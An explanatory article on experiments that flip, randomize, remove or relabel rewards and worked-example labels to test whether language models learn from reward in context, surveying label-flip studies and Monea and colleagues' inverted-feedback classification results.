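# Flipped and randomized rewards as tests of whether language models learn from reward in context

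## What is learning from reward in context, and how can changed rewards test for it?

In-context reinforcement learning is improvement by a language model over repeated attempts at a task, which researchers attribute to rewards shown in the model's prompt. The model writes an answer, a scoring procedure assigns it a reward, and both go into the prompt for the next attempt. The model's weights do not change between attempts. Later answers are often better than early ones, which may be because the model uses the rewards to keep what scored well and drop what scored badly. But the prompt also accumulates the model's own earlier answers, which might help even without rewards. Researchers try to separate these two explanations by reversing, randomizing, removing or rewording the rewards and checking whether the answers still improve. The method comes from earlier studies in which experimenters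 gave a model worked examples with the wrong labels.

### Prompts, weights and rewards

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. What it writes depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt (or context), the text it receives before it starts. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so anything the model learns during a session has to come through the prompt. If a user types three English sentences with their French translations, and then a fourth English sentence alone, the model will usually translate the fourth. Someone who knew the right answers had to supply the first three translations. Researchers use the term in-context learning when examples in the prompt change a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

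Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples of right answers. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way of solving sequential decision problems by trial and error. An agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, formally a function from what it observes to a probability for each possible action. One run through the task is an episode, and the answer, program or sequence of actions that the agent produces in it is an attempt, or trajectory. The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. Conventional algorithms adjust the agent's weights after it has gathered some experience, making actions that led to high rewards more probable and actions that led to low rewards less probable.

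In-context reinforcement learning does not adjust the policy's parameters. The policy takes in earlier episodes along with the current situation, and all adaptation has to happen in the forward pass, the computation that runs from the prompt to the next piece of text. Moeini and colleagues report the hypothesis that this computation carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm on the contents of the context. If so, performance should rise as the context accumulates information about the task. *TR-ICRL* (2026), a paper on a method for having models rethink their answers, gives much the same account, with the same condition that the context must stay relevant to the task.

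A language model could learn from reward in context even though its weights are fixed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of cases where the task or its rewards shift over time, points out that a model with fixed parameters can carry out an update-like decision rule inside its forward pass, much as a spreadsheet formula gives new outputs when the values in its cells change. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular language model does this with rewards.

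Moeini and colleagues define reinforcement learning algorithms broadly enough to include imitation learning, in which an agent reproduces behaviour it has observed. By that definition, a model that improved by imitating its own past answers might count as doing reinforcement learning, even if the scores had no influence on it. Experiments with changed rewards test the narrower claim that the reward causes the improvement.

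### The loop of attempts and scores

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that language models are in-context reinforcement learners, and they describe a minimal version of the procedure. At the start of each episode, they build a prompt from the model's earlier attempts, usually with their rewards, a description of the task, and an instruction about what to do with the attempts. The earlier attempts serve as the model's memory. The model answers, a reward function scores the answer, and both are stored for use in the next prompt. They put the word "Reward" before each score so that the model can tell what the number is.

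Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the same loop as a formula. If τ stands for an attempt and r for its reward, the memory at episode t is

Cₜ = ((τ₁, r₁), (τ₂, r₂), …, (τₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)),

and the model draws its next attempt from π(· | q, Cₜ), where q is the description of the task and π the model. The symbol π carries no index for time, because the model is the same in every episode. Its behaviour can drift only because Cₜ grows. Kwon and colleagues restrict themselves to this direct version, with raw attempts in the prompt, and set aside systems that first turn past attempts into written lessons.

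One of the sample prompts in Song and colleagues' paper is from the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. One attempt in the memory adds them all up to get 36 and has a reward of zero at every step. Another goes 9 + 10 = 19, then 19 − 13 = 6, then 6 + 4 = 10, with a reward of 3 for each of the first two steps and zero for the last. The same model assigned these rewards when prompted separately to judge whether 24 was still within reach. A reader who trusted the rewards would keep the first two steps and change the last one, which works because 6 × 4 = 24, but someone good at arithmetic could find the same fix without seeing the rewards. A better next attempt is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the rewards had any effect.

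The loop can also give the model a new input each time. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) use inputs such as a bank customer's query that belongs in one of 77 categories. Each episode is a single step, a setup called a contextual bandit. The reward is yes or no, and the prompt gives it in words. After a correct answer, the prompt repeats the answer and adds "Good job!", and after a wrong one it adds "You can do better!" When the task is the same every time, a model can do well by repeating a good earlier attempt, but when the queries are new, an old answer is useful only as a hint about which category goes with which sort of query.

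For programming tasks, Kwon and colleagues use the fraction of unit tests a program passes as the reward. A unit test runs the program on an input and checks its output against a known correct result. They also use ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments in which the model takes many actions per episode and earns a score of up to 100, with penalties such as −100 for disastrous moves. In every case, the natural comparison is with the no-context baseline, the model's performance with no past attempts in its prompt.

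### Ways of changing the reward

Suppose a memory holds three programs, A, B and C, alongside their test pass rates of 20%, 60% and 100%. An experimenter can edit the recorded pass rates without changing the programs.

| Condition | A | B | C | What the edit keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 20% | 60% | 100% | Everything |
| Flipped reward | 80% | 40% | 0% | The spacing of the scores, in reverse order |
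| Random reward (one possible draw) | 60% | 60% | 20% | The usual range of values |
| Shuffled rewards (one possible deal) | 60% | 100% | 20% | The exact set of scores |
| All zeros | 0% | 0% | 0% | The reward field and its format |
| Removed reward | – | – | – | The programs only |
| Relabelled reward | failure | partial success | success | The ranking |

A flip follows the rule

new reward = maximum − reward + minimum.

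On a scale from 0% to 100%, this turns 20%, 60% and 100% into 80%, 40% and 0%, which reverses the ranking of the programs. The flip destroys no information, since anyone who knew about it could undo it. The new scores depend on which endpoints the flip uses. With the lowest and highest observed scores, 20% and 100%, as endpoints, they would be 100%, 60% and 20%, and B would keep its score. On a scale from −100 to 100, the flip just changes the sign of each score. A flip can also shift the general level of the scores. A memory full of failures becomes one full of apparent successes, and a model might respond to that shift without attending to the ranking at all. In milder versions, Monea and colleagues invert a tenth of the rewards to imitate noisy feedback from people, and Kwon and colleagues, in one experiment, flip the score of a single attempt and leave the neighbouring scores unchanged.

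Randomizing rewards removes the link between an attempt and its score. Kwon and colleagues draw each replacement from the rewards that actually occurred, so the values still look ordinary. Some replacements will match the true reward by chance, and how many depends on the task. If attempts simply pass or fail and half of them pass, a random reward is correct half the time. If nine in ten pass, it is correct with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, so most rewards in the random condition are still correct.

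Shuffling randomly reassigns the existing scores among the attempts, so the memory contains the same set of numbers as before. Drawing new scores at random doesn't guarantee this, and might produce 60% three times. When all the scores differ, a shuffle leaves an average of one attempt with its original score, however many attempts there are. This hardly matters in a memory of ten attempts, but in a memory of three it means that a third of the scores are unchanged on average.

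Setting every reward to zero keeps the reward field but removes all differences in reward between the attempts. On most of these scales, zero also means that the attempt failed, so the prompt now labels even successful attempts as failures. Kwon and colleagues accordingly call this condition "All Failure". If behaviour changes, the cause could be the lost ranking or the apparent failures.

Removing the reward avoids false information, but it also shortens the prompt and changes its format, and the instruction above the memory may no longer fit. For example, Kwon and colleagues' instruction for programming introduces earlier attempts together with their unit-test success rates, which would be missing from the prompt if the reward were removed.

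Relabelling a reward changes its name or wording but ideally keeps its information. Kwon and colleagues divide the reward range into four equal parts and replace the numbers with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". This loses some detail, because a program that passes 80% of its tests and one that passes all of them both become a "success". Monea and colleagues express rewards as sentences, which loses no information because their rewards have only two values. Unlike a flip, relabelling keeps the reward true, so it can show whether a model responds to what a score means or to the words that express it.

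### Accumulating and fixed memory

In the loop described so far, the memory starts empty and each new attempt is added as the model produces it. Such systems would run this way in practice, but it makes the effects of changed rewards hard to interpret, because editing the scores also changes the model's later attempts.

Suppose two runs attempt the same programming task, one with true rewards and one with flipped rewards. Both start with an empty memory, so scores cannot influence the first attempt. That attempt is then stored with a different score in each run, which may change the second attempt, and the second attempt in turn influences the third. By the tenth episode, the two prompts contain different programs as well as different scores. If one run is now doing better, the cause may be the scores now in its prompt or the better programs that earlier scores led it to write. Luck can have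 a similar effect, because a run that happens to write a correct program in its second episode can copy it from then on. Repeating the experiment many times averages out the luck, but not the differences between programs that the scores caused.

In some loops, the reward also determines which past attempts the model sees. For example, one method that Monea and colleagues test stores only the answers that earned positive feedback. This selection could raise performance even in a model that could not interpret scores at all.

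A fixed memory blocks these routes. Kwon and colleagues draw five attempts per task from the model with no memory in the prompt, then present the same five under every reward condition. They sample several new answers for each condition and average the results, without adding the new answers to the memory. Only the reward field differs between prompts, so any difference between conditions that exceeds sampling noise must come from that field.

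A fixed memory tests only one step, in which the model reads some old attempts and writes a new one, so it could easily miss a small effect of the scores that compounds over fifty episodes. Five attempts drawn without regard to quality may also all earn the same score, which leaves no ranking for a flip to reverse. If all five score zero, for example, flipping the rewards gives all five a perfect score. It therefore makes sense to run both designs, using the accumulating memory to test whether the whole process depends on the reward and the fixed memory to measure the reward's effect with everything else held constant.

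### What four hypothetical models would do

It helps to predict what different kinds of model would do. Suppose the fixed memory again holds programs A, B and C, and the experimenter asks for another attempt at the same task. Suppose too that A, B and C are typical of what the model writes with no memory, so the no-context baseline is their average, 60%. The four models below are deliberately simplified to have one habit each.

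The *reward maximiser* writes a program like the one shown with the highest score. With true rewards, it copies C and passes every test. With flipped rewards, it copies A, which appears to pass 80% of the tests but really passes 20%. With random rewards, each of the three programs is equally likely to have the top score, so the maximiser's pass rate averages 60% over many draws. With the rewards removed, it has nothing to maximise and returns to the baseline.

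The *copier* picks a program from the memory at random and writes it out again, which is called replay. Its choice doesn't depend on the scores, so it averages 60% in every condition.

The *self-judge* reads the three programs, recognises from its own knowledge of programming that C is correct, and submits C. It would do so whatever rewards were shown beside the programs, so it passes every test in every condition. Song and colleagues appeal to a widely held hypothesis that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. If that is so, a language model could naturally be a self-judge, able to recognise a correct program even though it writes one only a third of the time.

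The *word-reactor* avoids any program whose score contains the word "failure" and chooses evenly among the rest. It has a semantic prior about that word, meaning an association learned in training, but no such reaction to numbers, so with numerical scores it behaves just like the copier. With the four verbal scores and true rewards, A is a "failure", so the word-reactor chooses between B and C and averages 80%. Flipping makes A a "success", B a "partial failure" and C a "failure", so it writes A and passes 20%.

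| Hypothetical model | True | Flipped | Random | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 100% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Copier | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Self-judge | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Word-reactor, numerical scores | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Word-reactor, verbal scores | 80% | 20% | 60% | 60% |

With numerical scores, a flip separates the reward maximiser from the other three because its performance drops from 100% to 20% while theirs does not change. Random or removed rewards would also distinguish it, but less clearly. They would lower its performance by only 40 points, because they remove a useful signal without replacing it with a harmful one, as a flip does. The flip therefore leaves the maximiser performing worse than it would with no memory. Kwon and colleagues likewise predict that if the model in their experiments were doing reinforcement learning, flipped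 rewards should bring its performance down to the no-context baseline or below. Repeating the flip with verbal scores identifies the word-reactor, whose performance falls only with verbal scores, whereas the maximiser's falls with both kinds.

Changing the rewards cannot distinguish the copier from the self-judge. The copier repeats old programs without assessing them, while the self-judge assesses them fairly well, but both produce a flat curve across reward conditions. The level of the curve may not distinguish them either, despite the gap in the table between 60% and 100%, because real copiers can beat the baseline. Correct programs may resemble one another more than faulty ones do, in which case a model that copied whatever recurred most often would favour correct programs without assessing them. A model may also improve merely from seeing text of the right kind, whether or not the labels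 or rewards are correct, which is called a domain effect. In the banking task, for example, past answers show the model what kind of category names are used, even where the feedback on those answers is wrong.

To separate these two, an experimenter has to change the attempts. If the memory contained only copies of A, the copier would fall to 20%, while the self-judge would see that A was faulty and could write its own program instead, scoring about 60%. Another approach is to count how often the model repeats earlier attempts. Kwon and colleagues reason that under reinforcement learning, high-reward attempts should reappear more often and low-reward ones less often. Under ordinary in-context learning, showing an attempt should make it more likely to reappear, whatever its reward.

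The banking task also shows how the prediction for a maximiser depends on the kind of reward. Each query belongs to one of 77 categories, so "correct" identifies the category, while "wrong" excludes only one. Inverted feedback swaps these labels, so a maximiser would learn to pair queries with the wrong categories and apply those pairings to similar queries later. Its accuracy should therefore fall even though no query repeats.

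Real models may mix these types, and mixtures are harder to detect. For example, a model might follow the score one time in ten and otherwise rely on its own judgement. Such a model would pass 100% of the tests with true rewards, 96% with random rewards and 92% with flipped rewards. The scores do influence it, but an experiment with few tasks and few repetitions could easily miss a drop of four or even eight points.

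## What did flipping the labels of worked examples show?

The reward experiments copy earlier studies in which the prompt contained worked examples of a classification task, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a review for the model to label. Experimenters randomized, reversed or renamed the labels without changing the reviews. An influential study in 2022 found that random labels hardly changed performance. Later studies found large changes, which depended on the model, the number of examples and the words used as labels.

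### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 worked examples and replaced each correct label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 datasets of multiple-choice questions and classification tasks such as detecting hate speech. Correctly labelled examples usually improved performance over a prompt without examples, and randomly labelled ones preserved most of the gain. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all models, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

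In a task with two labels, about half of randomly chosen labels are right, so the right and wrong examples roughly cancel out. Min and colleagues therefore also tried examples with only wrong labels, which should mislead a model that learns from them. MetaICL, a model with extra training in learning from examples, kept 92% of the examples' benefit in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% in multiple choice. In classification its performance fell by nearly 10%, but it still did better than with no examples.

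Min and colleagues then tested which other features of the examples helped. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection of text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of their setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When they removed either the labels or the inputs, the examples were generally no more useful than no examples.

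These gains come from the domain of the examples, and the model learned the link between a review and its sentiment in training. Min and colleagues wrote that their findings suggest models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up that link from the examples. They also accepted a broader sense of learning that includes adapting to the format and kind of text.

### Why the averages misled

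Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the small average losses hid large ones. They worked with 17 classification datasets, varied the percentage of correct labels, s, and fitted a straight line,

accuracy = β₀ + β₁s.

The slope β₁ is the number of points of accuracy gained for each extra 1% of correct labels. It averaged about 0.31, so by this fit, changing all the labels from correct to wrong lowers accuracy by about 31 points. On one hate-speech dataset the slope reached 0.815, and GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points higher with correct labels than with wrong ones. The lowest slope was slightly below zero.

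Part of the disagreement comes from how the experimenters obtained the model's answer. In the direct method, they take the label to which the model assigns the highest probability after the input. In the channel method, they take the label that makes the input most probable. Min and colleagues used both, but their main comparison relies on the channel method, which Yoo and colleagues found less sensitive to wrong labels.

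Poor performance can also hide the effect. A model that gains nothing from correct labels has nothing to lose from wrong ones, and where the slope was below 0.1, the models mostly struggled to do the task at all. Yoo and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of the examples' benefit depends on the labels being correct:

label effect ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no examples).

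Suppose a model scores 50% with no examples, 80% with correct labels and 65% with random ones. Correct labels add 30 points and randomizing them removes 15, a ratio of 0.5, so half of the benefit depends on correct labels. Min and colleagues acknowledged that the effect varies by dataset, and reported that random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a set of sentences from financial news.

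Accuracy also misses changes in confidence. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and one that gives it 0.55 both choose the right answer. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct label. They tested three families of open models, Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon, with every number of examples from zero to the most that fitted in the prompt. Wherever correctly labelled examples helped a model do better than guessing, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, the average log probability of the largest Llama 2 model fell by 0.51, which in natural logarithms means that the typical probability of the right answer fell to about 0.6 times what it had been.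 The damage grew with the number of examples, so a test with only 16 would have shown just part of it.

Kossen and colleagues also built a task from private messages between two of the authors. Given messages labelled with their writers, all but one of the models identified the writer of a new message more often than chance. No model could have seen this task or known the two people's writing styles beforehand, so the models that succeeded must have learned something from the labels in the prompt.

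### Reversed labels

Reversed labels, unlike random ones, contain a rule, and a model that learns it should give systematically wrong answers. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They gave each model 16 examples per class (32 for a task with two labels) and reversed a growing share of the labels until all were wrong, always scoring the answers against the true labels. On a two-label task, guessing would give 50%, and a model that followed the reversed examples would fall below that. A model that got 90% right with correct examples would get 10% if it flipped every answer.

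The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% when the examples had correct labels to 22.5% when all the labels were reversed. Reversing every one of its answers would have taken it to 9.7%. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and was often no lower than chance even when every label was wrong. GPT-3 fell to about chance but no further, which suggests that the reversed examples cancelled its semantic priors (its existing sense of what the labels mean) without replacing them.

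Wei, Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a semantic prior emerges as models grow. Their evidence that some models follow flipped labels is stronger than their evidence that size is the reason. They classed every GPT-3 model as "small", even the one with 175 billion parameters, because the GPT-3 models all behaved alike in this test. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002.

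Training also affected whether models followed flipped labels. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. It did not score below chance at any size, even with all the labels reversed. But text-davinci-002, one of the InstructGPT models, which were also trained to follow instructions, did follow the flipped labels, so instruction tuning doesn't always prevent this.

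Kossen and colleagues found a less sharp division between large and small models. They scored answers against the reversed labels, so a high score means the model followed the flip. Models scored well above chance, and Kossen and colleagues disputed the claim that small models do not change their predictions. But the models remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and more examples stopped narrowing that gap before the prompt was full. Telling a model that the labels were reversed helped at first, but stopped helping as examples accumulated.

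The order of the examples mattered too. In one experiment, half of the examples had ordinary labels and half had reversed ones. Models tended to follow whichever kind came last.

### Labels without a meaning

Flipped labels contradict the usual meanings of the words. To remove that conflict, Wei, Lu and colleagues replaced labels such as "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". The model then has to work out from the examples that "foo" goes with bad reviews and "bar" with good ones. Large models lost little accuracy after this change, while small ones lost much more. On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, but the version with 540 billion did far better.

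Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest version, but it was worse at following reversed labels. Instruction tuning apparently improved its ability to learn arbitrary pairings and strengthened its semantic priors even more. A model that keeps giving true labels after a flip may therefore be able to learn from examples but give more weight to what the words usually mean.

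Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the two abilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the inputs and labels in the prompt but not the way they are paired. If x is the new input, y its label, and xᵢ and yᵢ the inputs and labels of the examples, then

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

Reassigning the labels among the inputs would change nothing on the right-hand side. In task learning, the model acquires the pairing itself.

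Pan and colleagues measured recognition with random labels, and learning with numbers, letters or symbols instead of the usual words. They reassigned these substitutes in every prompt because even "0" has a negative association from training. Across 16 datasets, recognition barely improved with larger models or more examples. With random labels, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored about 10 points above guessing. Learning improved with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with the substitute labels as with the ordinary ones. This helps explain the results of Min and colleagues, who ran most of their experiments with 16 examples on models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. In those conditions, performance depends mostly on recognition.

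A model may also copy labels from the examples without learning any rule. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked models with up to 8 billion parameters to classify descriptions of animals as dog or cat. The eight examples carried the nonsense labels foo, bar, vex, nit and orb, assigned without regard to the descriptions. The four models in this test put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words, and less than 0.2% on "dog" for descriptions of dogs.

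In another of Liu's conditions, all eight examples had the label "cat", and accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 12% or less in all six models tested. A score below 50% therefore doesn't always mean that a model has learned a reversed rule, because it may have just copied the label in the examples. A flip experiment can rule out this explanation by showing both labels equally often. A model that only copied one label or the other would then score about 50%, and to score lower it would have to use the way the examples pair descriptions with labels.

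### Training a model to follow its examples

Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" force a model to rely on how inputs are paired with labels, so researchers can also use them for training. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets, after removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols from a pool of about 30,000. None of the training data had flipped labels.

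They then tested the models on different datasets, with four examples per class and all labels reversed. They also reversed the answer key, so a higher score means the model followed the flipped labels more often. Before symbol tuning, Flan-PaLM scored far below random guessing because it kept giving the true labels. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion parameters, 33.7 for the one with 62 billion, and 34.0 for the one with 540 billion.

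On some datasets the tuned models clearly followed the reversed labels. But on average they only reached about chance accuracy, so symbol tuning weakened the labels' old meanings without reliably replacing them with the reversed ones. The smallest model also lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary tasks with meaningful labels. Evidently, how a model responds to flipped labels depends on its training, and can change even when that training contains no flips.

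### Tests on newer models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot learn reversed labels. The prompts contained at most eight examples in total, a quarter of the number that Wei, Lu and colleagues used for two-label tasks. They also kept an instruction naming the task and its labels, which encouraged the models to give the labels their usual meanings. The table gives the results on SST-2 with eight examples. The last column shows the share of answers that match the reversed labels, which is 100% minus the accuracy with reversed examples because the task has only two labels.

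| Model | Accuracy, correct examples | Accuracy, reversed examples | Answers that follow the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 63.0% | 37.0% |
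| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 81.6% | 18.4% |

Krishna Kumar's main evidence that models cannot follow a flip is a measure called the semantic override rate, which is exactly zero for every model on every task. If y is the true label and φ(y) the reversed one, the definition is

override rate = P(answer = y and answer = φ(y)).

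But a reversed label always differs from the true one. To count towards the rate, the answer to a positive review would have to be both "positive" and "negative". The rate would be zero even for a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly, so it shows nothing about these models. The paper's abstract describes the rate as correctness under flipped labels, but that description would fit the last column of the table instead.

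The results in that column are more mixed. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B followed the flip in about half of its answers, which is also what guessing would produce. Eight flipped examples were enough to bring its accuracy down from over 90%, but not to make it reliably follow the opposite rule. The base version, which has had no instruction tuning, followed the flip more often than not. Its accuracy was 66.4% with four flipped examples and 37.4% with eight, so more examples might have lowered it further. The three Gemma models show no steady trend with size.

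Krishna Kumar's conclusion has better support from a task in which models sorted news into four topics. The examples replaced each correct topic with the next one in a cycle. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the replacement topic 20.8% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing.

With longer prompts, models might switch fully to the flipped labels. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with hundreds of examples. Liu cites it as evidence that such prompts can overcome biases from training, and Krishna Kumar cites it for the difficulty that smaller models still have. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of the many-shot paper's tests, in which the positive, neutral and negative labels for financial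 news are swapped, using the same instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as its main model. With enough examples, the model adopted the new labels, but it needed substantially more examples than it did to take on a personality such as a narcissist's.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, report that even models with about 1 billion parameters can learn reversed labels. They gave seven models up to 32 examples of tasks such as hate-speech detection and scored the answers against the reversed labels. All seven scored higher than they did with no examples. But a model given no examples has no information that the labels are reversed, so it starts from a low score. The gain shows that the examples moved the answers towards the reversed rule, though a model could improve this way and still do no better than guessing.

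Flipped labels may be harder to learn in reasoning tasks. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) swapped "Yes" and "No" in a set of navigation puzzles and tested Google's open Gemma-2 models on them. Putting examples in the prompt was not very effective, while adjusting the models' weights on the examples (fine-tuning) worked much better. Adding a statement that all answers were flipped improved the fine-tuned models further.

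All these recent flip tests used fairly small open models. They leave open how the strongest current models would respond, especially with long prompts.

### How a reward differs from a label

A label specifies what the model should output, while a reward only rates a particular output. With two possible labels, this makes little difference, since learning that "positive" was wrong is as good as learning that "negative" is right. With more possible labels, a reward is much less informative. In Monea and colleagues' banking task, which has 77 categories, a correct label carries log₂ 77, or about 6.3, bits of information, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit. If the model is guessing, and so is right only one time in 77, the reward carries only about 0.1 bits on average.

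Labels can also supply an answer the model would never have found, whereas a reward exists only for outputs the model has tried. If no program in the memory works, accurate scores can identify the best of the failures but can't supply a working program.

Labels and rewards also occupy different places in the prompt. In a worked example, the label is in the position where the model's own answer will go, so the model can follow a reversed label just by continuing the pattern. In a memory of past attempts, the attempt is in that position and the reward is a comment on it. Flipping the reward doesn't change the text the model would imitate. To respond to the flip, the model has to compare the attempts, favour those with high scores and avoid what was in the others. A model could therefore follow reversed labels and still ignore reversed rewards.

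## Does a model still learn a classification task when its feedback is inverted?

In experiments by Monea and colleagues, a model sorted short texts into categories and received feedback only on whether each guess was right. With true feedback, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B became much more accurate. It also improved when the experimenters removed or inverted the feedback, but only about half as much. When they gave the categories meaningless names, the model learned only with feedback.

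### The stream of queries

Monea and colleagues used five datasets. Banking77, the banking task, has 77 categories, such as declined card payments and declined cash withdrawals. CLINC150 has requests to a virtual assistant in 150 categories, and NLU has similar spoken-style commands in 68. The other two datasets use the TREC questions, which the model sorts by the type of answer they call for. The coarse version has 6 types, such as "human" and "location", and the fine version divides these into 50, with separate types for cities and countries, for example.

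A program checks each answer against the hidden correct label and stores the query, answer and feedback as one episode. The published code of Monea and colleagues runs through 10,000 queries this way for Banking77, CLINC150 and NLU, and 5,000 for the TREC tasks. After every 500 queries, it tests the model on 500 held-out queries. These never enter the model's memory, so a rise in test accuracy can't come from repeating a stored answer to the same query.

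The experimenters compared three ways of building the prompt from the stored episodes:

- *Naive* includes successes and failures alike, with their feedback. When the episodes no longer fit, it favours recent ones.
- *Naive+* includes only successes, and makes the model's choices more random.
- *Stochastic* also includes only successes, but draws a new random sample of them for every query. Each stored success has a 10% chance of appearing.

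The two modified methods address a weakness that made learning with Naive prompts unstable. A model that always chooses the category it currently thinks most likely may never try the right one, and so never receive praise for it. Naive+ encourages the model to try other options, which researchers call exploration, by raising the temperature from 1 to 2. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its choices, and at 2, probabilities become proportional to their square roots. A 9 to 1 preference between two categories becomes 3 to 1, so the model chooses the less likely one a quarter of the time instead of a tenth.

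Stochastic leaves the temperature at 1 and varies the prompt instead. If the memory holds 3,000 successes, a prompt contains about 300 of them, and only about 30 of those will appear again in the next prompt. The model might therefore answer two similar queries differently because it has seen different examples. The sampling also keeps prompts shorter. According to the paper, 34 banking episodes fit into 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and 74 fit into 8,192, so each additional episode takes about 100 tokens. A prompt with 300 episodes would need about 30,000 tokens, and one with all 3,000 would need about 300,000.

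Naive+ and Stochastic discard the failures, so they could raise accuracy even if the model ignored the feedback. To test whether the feedback affects the model, the experimenters had to include the failures.

### What happened when the feedback changed

Monea and colleagues tested this in ablations, experiments that remove or alter one part of a method. They kept the Stochastic method's random sampling but changed which episodes it could draw on and what feedback came with them. The table gives the test accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on two of the datasets, with the no-context baseline in the first row and accuracy at the end of training in the others.

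| Episodes and feedback in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| No past episodes | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Successes only, true feedback | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Successes and failures, true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Successes and failures, 10% of feedback inverted | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| Successes and failures, feedback removed | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Successes and failures, all feedback inverted | 28.2% | 44.8% |

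The clearest evidence that the model uses the feedback comes from the runs that kept both successes and failures. No program filtered out wrong answers in those runs, so true feedback could help only if the model responded to its wording. True feedback ended 15.0 points above removed feedback on Banking77 and 19.4 points above it on CLINC150. Its advantage over inverted feedback was 17.6 points on Banking77 and 13.4 on CLINC150. Because the memories accumulated, some of the advantage may have come from the stored answers being better.

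Feedback accounts for only part of the improvement. Without any feedback, accuracy still rose by 13.6 points on Banking77 and 14.2 on CLINC150. With all the feedback inverted, it rose by 11.0 and 20.2 points. These gains are too large to call "negligible", as Monea and colleagues do. On Banking77, the gain without feedback was nearly half the 28.6-point gain with correct feedback. Their phrase elsewhere in the paper, "the domain effect observed with semantic labels", fits the results better.

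The inverted condition also shows that the model did not simply treat the feedback as correct. Before it has any memory, the model answers about 83% of the banking queries wrongly, so under inversion most of its early answers are wrong but receive positive feedback. Maximising this reward would have pushed accuracy below the initial 17.2%, but accuracy rose to 28.2%, close to the result with no feedback. On CLINC150, the model scored higher with inverted feedback than with none.

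Each percentage comes from 500 test queries, so the standard error is about 2.2 points for a score near 50% and about 3.1 points for the difference between two such scores. True feedback outperforms both removed and inverted feedback by more than four standard errors on both datasets. The gains without feedback are also too large to be noise from sampling the test queries. But inverted feedback outperforms removed feedback on CLINC150 by 6 points, which is less than two standard errors and might be chance.

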